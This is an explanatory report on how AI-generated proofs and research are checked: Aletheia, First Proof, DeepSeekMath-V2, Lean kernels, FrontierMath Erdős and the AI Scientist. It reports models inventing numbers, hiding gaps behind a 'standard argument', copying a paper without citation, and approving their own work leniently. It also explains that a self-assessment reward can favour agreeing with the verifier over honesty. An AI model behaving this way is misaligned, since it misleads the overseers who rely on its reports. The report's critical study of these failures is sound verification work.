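The percentages are the verifier's precision under increasingly strict definitions of success. Precision is 31.5% if any valid proof counts and 2% if only new mathematics counts. The table leaves out 12 answers that the mathematicians found too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended. With those included, the technically correct share is between 30% and 35%.

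The 1.9% figure (13 out of 700) isn't the rate at which Aletheia proves open conjectures. Most of the 13 already had published solutions, and nobody knows how many of the other problems Aletheia could have solved.

The verifier accepted 137 answers that the mathematicians found fundamentally flawed, more than twice the number of correct answers it accepted. At most 625 problems lacked a correct answer, so its false positive rate was at least 22%, counting one answer per problem and ignoring the ambiguous ones. Its sensitivity is unknown because the team had too few experts to check the 488 problems on which the verifier accepted nothing.

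Aletheia's generator and verifier both run on Gemini, so they may make the same mistakes. The study doesn't compare this verifier with a different one, so it can't show how many of the 137 errors came from self-approval bias and how many any model would have missed. The mathematicians who did the first round of grading may also have rejected some correct proofs, because most were not specialists in the relevant field and they worked quickly to cut the list to 27 candidates for closer study.

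#### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers were mathematically worthless because they answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's website, so it often chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous technical term. In other cases, a condition was missing from the website's version of the problem or from Erdős's original. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as stated on the website, which matched the statement in one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that the paper's version was itself wrong.

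Problem 654 shows how much a missing condition can matter. It concerns *n* points in a plane, no four of them on a circle, and asks whether at least one point must have almost *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample:

1. Put half of the points on a vertical line and half on a horizontal line, in pairs that lie equally far on either side of the crossing.
2. Choose the positions so that no four points lie on a circle. Aletheia used powers of 3 on one line and powers of 2 on the other.
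3. Take any point on the vertical line. Both members of each horizontal pair are equally far from it, so the *n*/2 horizontal points give only *n*/4 distances.
4. The other vertical points give fewer than *n*/2 distances, so the total is below 3*n*/4.

The proof is correct and answers the question as stated on the website. But elsewhere Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this construction. Aletheia identified the extra condition and attempted that version, but its solution was incorrect. Feng and colleagues therefore count the problem as only partly solved.

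#### Why the number of new solutions fell

At one point the team believed that nine of Aletheia's solutions were new. The number fell to five after more searching and after outside experts had seen the results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, repeats that figure, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives four.

The two surveys differ because the original paper changed. Its first version listed two complete solutions (problems 652 and 1051) and three partial ones (654, 935 and 1040). A revision in February 2026 removed problem 935 from the partial solutions but kept the total at thirteen, presumably because the team had learned of an earlier solution to that problem. Four is therefore a better count than five, although it could fall again, since Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

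Checking novelty took longer than checking the proofs. One earlier paper is enough to show that a result is not new, and any search can miss that paper. A remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089, apparently without its writers knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a problem from a 2012 test for selecting China's olympiad team.

Aletheia apparently worked out its solution to problem 397 itself, since there is no sign in the logs that it looked up the answer. But it could have learned the idea in training, a risk that the team calls "subconscious plagiarism" and that searching the logs can't rule out.

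The team judged that none of the five new solutions in the first version deserved its own research paper, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. The solution to Problem 652 follows directly from known results. The most interesting solution is to Problem 1051, which asks whether the sum of a certain infinite series must be irrational. Mathematicians working with Aletheia and Gemini later extended that solution into a paper.

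### First Proof

Many of the difficulties with the Erdős problems came from their age and scattered sources. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof, which instead used ten questions from their own current research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had already proved each answer in roughly five pages or less but had not published the proofs. They encrypted their solutions and gave everyone about a week to try the questions.

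Before releasing the questions, the organisers tried them on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could produce confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Some of the wrong answers addressed an easier question. For example, question 3 explicitly excluded a trivial construction, but the models offered that construction or a slight variation.

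Using unpublished questions did not remove all doubt about novelty. A proof nearly identical to the answer to question 9 already existed. The best AI answer to question 10 was better than the organiser's own, but its main idea was in an earlier paper that the model did not cite.

#### How people chose the attempts

OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model that was still in training. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some questions, staff also chose the best of several attempts, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The published proofs therefore show what the model could do with some help from people who could recognise a good proof.

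The Aletheia team intervened less. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the agent, A and B, which ran on different Gemini models. Nobody prompted either version for corrections. Both answered the same six questions and left the other four unanswered. The team then used its own expertise to choose a preferred answer to each of the six.

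| Question | OpenAI's view of its proof | Experts on Aletheia A | Experts on Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Probably correct, then withdrawn | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | Probably correct | Correct | Misread the question |
| 6 | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
| 7 | No claim | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | No claim | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 |
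| 9 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |

(Neither developer claimed to have solved questions 1 and 3.)

OpenAI first said that six of its proofs were likely to be correct. Within a week it withdrew its proof for question 2, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's own estimate, based on feedback from experts, is that the other five are likely to be correct.

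Aletheia's headline result is six correct answers out of six, with four questions left unanswered. This result counts only the better of two answers to each question. Experts accepted nine of the twelve answers, or 75%. Someone who couldn't tell which answer was right and picked one at random would get 4.5 of the six questions right on average.

Even so, 75% is far above the 31.5% for the Erdős problems. The agent had improved in the meantime, but the questions were also better posed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the verifier had improved.

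The experts disagreed only about question 8. None of the seven found an error in B's proof, but two considered it incomplete because one step lacked detail. The team had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions, and the experts interpreted that standard differently. Some of the experts who judged Aletheia's answers had ties to Google, and the organisers did not grade any submissions in this round.

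#### A mistake that several models made

Version A's proof for question 7 relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. The rule can fail for infinite spaces, and the organisers had seen the same mistake in proofs from the public models. Aletheia's verifier accepted the proof. In a final check, Gemini 3 Deep Think classified the proof as fixable and revised it, but the flaw remained.

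*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later used the same proof to test AI checkers. It reports that GPT-5.4, a model from another company, had difficulty stating precisely why the argument fails. Published counterexamples are rare, and the model lacked knowledge of any. The researchers had to shorten the proof and add an assumption to keep the checker from raising other objections. As with the judges that Kohli and Zinner studied, using a checker from a different developer does not help much if the knowledge it needs is rare in every developer's models.

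#### A second round with independent referees

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers themselves ran the AI systems so that nobody could help the systems or choose between their attempts. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems built on public models. About 30 specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

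The referees often found proofs that gave routine steps in great detail but passed over the hardest step as a "standard argument". An evaluator that rewards thoroughness could easily accept such a proof, because most of it is thorough. Some proofs also cited papers for results that those papers did not contain.

A passing grade in this round means only that the mathematics is sound. The work may still be unoriginal or poorly credited. The organisers told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. Three systems passed problem 2, a variation on Richard Schwartz's published result about Möbius bands. One of them followed Schwartz's paper almost line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for that.

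The university systems could improve on the model they were built on, but they cost more. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems, while a University of California, Los Angeles system that called the same model many times cost $4,799. These figures don't include the referees' time.

### Training a model to assess its own proofs

Few experts are available to check proofs, so developers would like a generator to recognise its own bad ones. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an attempt to train this ability in a generator that had judged its own proofs too leniently. DeepSeek trained three abilities in turn: judging proofs, judging criticisms of proofs, and writing proofs with an honest assessment attached.

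To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and gave a score. It received a larger reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

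A verifier could still earn the full reward by inventing faults in a bad proof, as long as it gave the right score. The developers therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its criticisms. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. However, the same meta-verifier supplied the training signal and measured the improvement.

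#### The reward for honesty

The generator writes a proof and then assesses it by the same rules. Leaving out a check on formatting, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of self-assessment

The proof score comes from the verifier, and the meta-verifier rates the quality of the self-assessment. The table assumes a quality of 1.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
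|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that produces a worthless proof receives no reward if it rates the proof as perfect and a reward of 0.24 if it reports that the proof is flawed. It receives the highest reward if it finds and fixes the faults, then correctly reports that none remain.

The second row shows a weakness of this method when the verifier misses a fatal error in a proof. The verifier gives the proof a score of 1, so the generator earns 1.00 for claiming the proof is perfect but only 0.76 for truthfully reporting the error. The training rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right.

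The verifier has to keep up as the generator improves. Shao and colleagues did this by running the verifier many times on each new proof and having the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. If none of the reported faults held up, the proof counted as correct. This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

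#### Results and later work

For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit for another |
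| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 |

The experts' grades are better evidence than the scores the model gave itself. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on most of the others it had correctly identified what was wrong with its proof. This suggests that training can make self-assessment much more reliable on competition problems, although the number of cases is small.

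Repeating a check helps most when the checker sometimes notices the flaw. If each check has a 90% chance of missing an error and the checks are independent, the error passes all 64 checks only about 0.1% of the time. An error that the model never recognises, like the one in Aletheia's proof for question 7, would pass every time.

Competition problems are also carefully worded and come with known solutions, so they do little to test whether a proof addresses the intended problem or whether its result is new. Later systems have had to address both questions. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that extracted open questions from research papers and made 3,800 automated attempts to answer them, but its results still needed human assessment. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, OpenAI published its model Astra's solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, each with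 a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the logic. People still had to establish that the formal statements matched the intended problems and that nobody had solved those problems before.

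## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Aletheia's verifier accepted some flawed answers, and mathematicians had to read every accepted answer to find them. When a proof is written in Lean, a program checks the logic, so people can concentrate on what the program cannot check, mainly whether the theorem is the one they wanted proved.

### What Lean checks

Lean users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Most of them build on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that human experts have checked. Lean expands each proof into a fully detailed version, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mistakes in other parts of Lean don't let a false theorem through, because every proof has to pass the kernel. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a professor or a language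 model wrote the proof. If a model skips the hardest step by calling it a "standard argument", as some did in First Proof, Lean reports an error.

According to the Lean reference manual, when Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and the libraries it imports. People still have to answer several questions that this check does not settle.

| Question | Who or what answers it |
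|---|---|
| Does every step follow logically? | The kernel |
| Does the proof assume anything unproved? | Lean lists the axioms, and a person decides whether they are acceptable |
| Does the formal statement mean what was intended? | People who know both Lean and the subject |
| Is the result new? | People who search the literature |

It is usually easy to check whether a Lean proof has gaps or relies on extra axioms. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or declare a new axiom to avoid proving something, but both appear when Lean lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other name on the list is a warning.

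### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it but accept a one-line disproof, so a system asked to settle the question either way could appear to refute Fermat's Last Theorem.

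A mistake can also make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose someone corrects the first error by requiring positive numbers, but accidentally also requires *c* to be smaller than *a*. Then *cⁿ* is always smaller than *aⁿ*, so *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* can never equal *cⁿ*. Lean would accept a short, correct proof of this statement, but it wouldn't prove Fermat's theorem.

An expert would spot either mistake at a glance, but some statements are much longer. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's formal classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. Xena describes the existence of Axiom's proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. This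 is reasonable, because leaving a group out would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But a definition that covered too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof can't rule out every mistake.

### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof was invalid and exploited a different bug in each program. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report, and nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier.

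A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developer had carried over that part of the design. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, a second program gives less protection when it shares the first one's mistakes.

Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof checker, doubted that extra kernels were worth the trouble. His blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) argues that no independent checker was known to have caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a specialised OpenAI model had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection, but because people had gone looking for those bugs, it doesn't show how often a false proof would be accepted by accident.

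Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche is not completely independent of that kernel. Another kernel, con-ron, is con-leche translated into a different programming language, which protects against errors in the software that compiles con-leche.

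### OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI's ten August 2026 results include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, about whether certain algebraic structures determine the groups they come from, and solutions to three Erdős problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of the company's model Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs, which OpenAI calls certificates. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation at OpenAI's prices for its Sol model.

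The certificates passed the easier checks. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on the blog of the software company noze, reports that the main files contained no missing proofs and relied only on the three standard axioms. OpenAI listed the twelve main formal statements, so a mathematician checking what Lean had verified could read those instead of all 249 pages. At publication, the files were marked "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had done the checking up to then.

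#### An error that was not there

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collected 18 assessments of the ten chapters and found no confirmed error in a main result. An earlier version had reported one in chapter 6, which concerns two players who play many copies of a quantum game at once. The argument uses the average probability that the players lose another copy, given that they have won certain others. The manuscript uses a bar over a symbol to indicate losing, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers read the formula as the probability of winning.

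Their objection was plausible for the altered formula, and they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. The Lean certificate could not have settled the matter by itself, because it establishes that the formal theorem is true, but the printed argument for that theorem could still contain a wrong step.

In another case, the text was faulty even though a formal proof existed. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a published theorem in quantum complexity theory. The printed theorem required a parameter *k* to be at least *md*, but a later step works only if *k* is at least 400*md*. The Lean version uses the stricter condition and reaches the same conclusion. If *md* is 100, a reader could apply the printed theorem when *k* is 500, even though the formal proof covers only values of 40,000 or more.

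Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that mismatches between formal and written proofs are a general problem. A model asked to prove a given theorem in Lean succeeds if it finds any valid proof, even one that does not follow the written proof. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. This means Lean has not checked the written argument, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem if its formal statement is right.

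Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because prose can be ambiguous. This doesn't prevent an expert from checking whether a particular statement matches its formal version.

#### What other mathematicians added

The assessments varied. For Chapter 8, on the largest possible volume of certain shapes, one reviewer asked for minor revisions, while another asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider the checking of that written proof incomplete, even though its certificate has no gaps. They organised the review project and took part in it, and they warn that 18 assessments do not mean 18 independent reviewers.

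Later research further supports some of the results. A separate paper strengthened the seventh result, which concerns how hard it is to find the nearest point in a lattice. The stronger theorem implies the original if both use the same definitions. The mathematician Shuoxing Zhou independently found a counterexample to Connes's conjecture, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou's work confirms that the conjecture is false, but not OpenAI's stronger claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples of a particular kind.

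### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Xena attributes all three withdrawals to a sign error.

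The three withdrawals, all of manuscripts without code, are very little evidence that the manuscripts with code were more reliable. If errors were equally common in both groups, three independent errors would all fall among the manuscripts without code about one time in six, and these three weren't independent if they shared the same sign error. The better reason to trust the manuscripts with code is that the kernel would reject a proof with the wrong sign.

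However, that applies only to what the code proves. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Buzzard suspects that the company released the manuscripts before it had finished the formal proofs.

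By mid-November nobody had systematically checked the rest of the code, although Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures. The number of manuscripts with Lean code is therefore an upper limit on the number of main results Lean has confirmed. The three early withdrawals are also a poor guide to the number of errors in the other papers, since people can't read hundreds of research manuscripts in a day.

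### A vague question with a formal answer

Erdős problem 728 asks how large *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*!*b*! divides *n*!*k*!. (*n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, so 4! is 24.) Without further conditions, the question has easy answers. If *a* equals *n*, for instance, then *k* equals *b*, so the two products are identical and *k* can be as large as you like. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such cases, but the version on Bloom's website did not make clear how.

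Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a formal Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle, based on an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem. After discussing what Erdős had intended, people on the website's forum decided that it was only a partial solution.

The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version they had agreed on, and Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version on 6 January. The kernel accepted both proofs, and only the forum's discussion of the question showed that one was a partial solution and the other a full one.

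A forum member searched the literature for an earlier solution to this problem and found none, though they had often found one for other problems that AI had supposedly solved. But the result was close to existing work, and the mathematician Carl Pomerance soon obtained very similar results by adapting one of his earlier papers. Sothanaphan, with help from ChatGPT, had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics so that people could see how it worked.

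### FrontierMath Erdős

Announcements like these rarely include the number of problems a system tried and failed to solve. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures from the website, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Where a problem was vague, Bloom picked one version before any model tried it, which avoids the difficulty with problem 728.

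A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and only an accepted formal proof counts. A program called Comparator makes the decision. According to the manual for Lean, it starts from a trusted "challenge" file that contains the theorem without a proof. It then checks three things:

1. The submission proves exactly the theorem in the challenge file, and has not changed any definition on which the theorem depends.
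2. The proof uses only permitted axioms.
3. The kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it again from scratch.

The model works on a separate machine without internet access, so tampering with its own copy of Lean achieves nothing. A persuasive but wrong argument gets no credit. The main remaining risk is a misstated conjecture. Volunteers and others had already written 50 of the formal statements for a public library. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of those.

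Five models had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Two older OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Astra's budget was larger than intended because its prices were not yet public and the researchers' estimate was about half the real cost. To correct for this, they excluded a third solution, which had cost $405.

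Adamczewski and Bloom then spent much more on extra attempts with Astra, which brought the total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, although the table shows low costs for the extra solutions. Another 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures solved nothing. Someone who saw only the five successes would greatly underestimate what it cost to find them.

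The score may also understate the models' mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while writing it in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. Experts grading the same argument as an ordinary written proof would have given it credit.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026), so ordinary peer review was impossible.

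Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof, explains how they answered each one:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** The communities used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
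2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same file containing the detailed proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** The communities wrote a short file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other people accepted it. They worked from an exported file that could not run any code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere with them.

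The first answer is especially strong because nobody could have written the statement to suit Alpöge's argument. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof. OpenAI's ten results lacked this advantage because the model that found the arguments also formalised them.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). His check also covered the generalised hypothesis, which extends the original to a larger family of functions. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof.

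Claude helped with some of the checking as well as the proof. It had written con-leche, and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run the tests. Its involvement matters less than it would with an LLM judge, because the verdicts came from ordinary programs rather than Claude's opinion. Chris Bailey, not Claude, had created nanoda, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that others could repeat the tests.

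On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a version of the proof with identical theorem statements and only about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. Rubinstein's computers did not allow Comparator's protective sandbox, but Andrew Sutherland at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repeated the check with the sandbox on and got the same result.

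Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a guide in the style of classical number theory. The guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements but does not fully prove any of them, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the rest of the argument.

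## AI-run research judged by reviewers, scientists and experiments

Most research findings can't be checked by a program the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. If an AI system reports that a new training method makes a model more accurate, a program can rerun the code, but someone still has to judge whether the comparison was fair and the conclusion follows. Developers have used AI reviewers and human scientists to make these judgments, and in some fields further experiments can settle some of the questions.

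### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, proposes a machine-learning research idea, writes and runs the code, writes a paper about the results and then reviews the paper. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the first version. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes the latest version. A longer edition from June, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), adds details of how the team tested the system's automated reviewer.

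The reviewer is OpenAI's o4-mini. It receives the text of a paper and the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, and writes five separate reviews. It doesn't search the literature or look at the experiment's logs. The same model then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept the paper. All five reviews come from the same prompt, so they can share o4-mini's mistakes.

Yamada and colleagues compared its verdicts with the decisions of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. For a human benchmark, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and measured how well the other committee matched them.

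| | Human committee | AI reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | AI reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 83% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 45% | 52% |

The AI reviewer does as well as the human committee on balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), even on papers from 2025, whose decisions it could not have learned in training. But it makes different mistakes, accepting about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human committee accepted 17% of those that the other committee had rejected. The longer edition's appendix calls these two false positive rates comparable, but its own figures contradict this.

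The difference matters most when good papers are rare, as they may be in the output of an automated system. If 5% of the papers deserved acceptance and the 2025 error rates applied, about 8% of the papers the AI reviewer accepted would deserve it, compared with 13% for the human committee. Both figures are low because peer review is noisy. The comparison is rough because the papers came from different conferences and both sets of error rates are measured against committee decisions, even though a committee can reject a correct paper for being dull or accept one with a false result.

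The reviewer's leniency depends heavily on the prompt and the model. In a separate comparison, telling o4-mini to reject papers when it was uncertain cut its false positive rate from 45% to 18% and its sensitivity from 85% to 59%, bringing both much closer to the human committee's rates. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so Yamada and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement and kept the original prompt. As the reviewer, GPT-4o had a false positive rate of only 3%, but it rejected 88% of the papers that ICLR had accepted.

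#### What outsiders found

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version of the system themselves, using GPT-4o. They asked it to make recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products) use less energy, and gave it two starting ideas. It added ten of its own and classified all twelve as novel, although several were well-known techniques. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

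In one experiment, the AI Scientist evaluated a method of testing a model by splitting the data into a variable number of parts. Its plan called for two, three, four and five parts, but it always used two, and it didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. Its results made the new method look more accurate than the standard one, which is impossible because the new method can only save energy.

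The built-in reviewer rejected all seven papers. Some of its objections were reasonable, such as the use of a single small dataset, but it overlooked the missing sections and the flawed experiments. A reviewer can reach the right verdict without noticing what is wrong, which is the problem DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses in mathematics. The built-in reviewer would probably have rejected most papers anyway. When Beel and colleagues gave it ten papers written by humans, five of which a conference had accepted, it recommended only one, which the conference had rejected. It must therefore have rejected all five accepted papers, though the study gives the number as four. This is consistent with Sakana's own comparison, in which GPT-4o was also harsh.

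The failure rates come from one topic, one dataset and an old model, so they are a poor guide to the current system. The experiment with the fixed number of parts shows a more general difficulty. The code ran and produced a plausible result, and only someone who knew what the method could and couldn't do could tell that it was wrong.

#### The workshop test

Sakana also submitted three AI-written papers to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' consent, a test first reported in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). The human reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned.

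The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. At that rate, three typical submissions would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time, so the result is compatible with the AI papers being as good as typical submissions or much worse. Sakana's researchers also reviewed the papers themselves and thought that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

The three papers came from a lot of human selection. Yamada and colleagues started with 161 ideas, and for the three they chose, the system made 30 attempts at the experiments and 37 drafts. At each stage, people picked the most promising output, checking that the code implemented the idea and that the figures and citations were in order. The team points out that the system would have produced the three papers without this filtering, along with many others. But a user without experts to choose among the drafts would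 receive all of them, and nobody knows how many would have passed.

### Choosing the best result after seeing the scores

Sakana disclosed its selection of drafts, but readers of a paper may have no way to see selection that happens inside an automated experiment.

Suppose an agent tries 150 versions of a training method, none of which has any effect, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. By luck alone, the best version will appear to improve the score by about 8 points. If the agent writes a paper about that version alone, its reviewers will see a tidy experiment with an 8-point gain. Retesting the version on data not used to select it would, on average, show no gain.

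*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo et al., 2025) includes this kind of selection among the hidden errors of AI research systems. Luo and colleagues found such errors much easier to detect with a system's logs and code than from the finished paper alone. In the example, the log would contain the other 149 attempts. Beel and colleagues also want AI-generated studies to come with complete logs, including abandoned runs. Software can record every attempt automatically, which few human researchers do.

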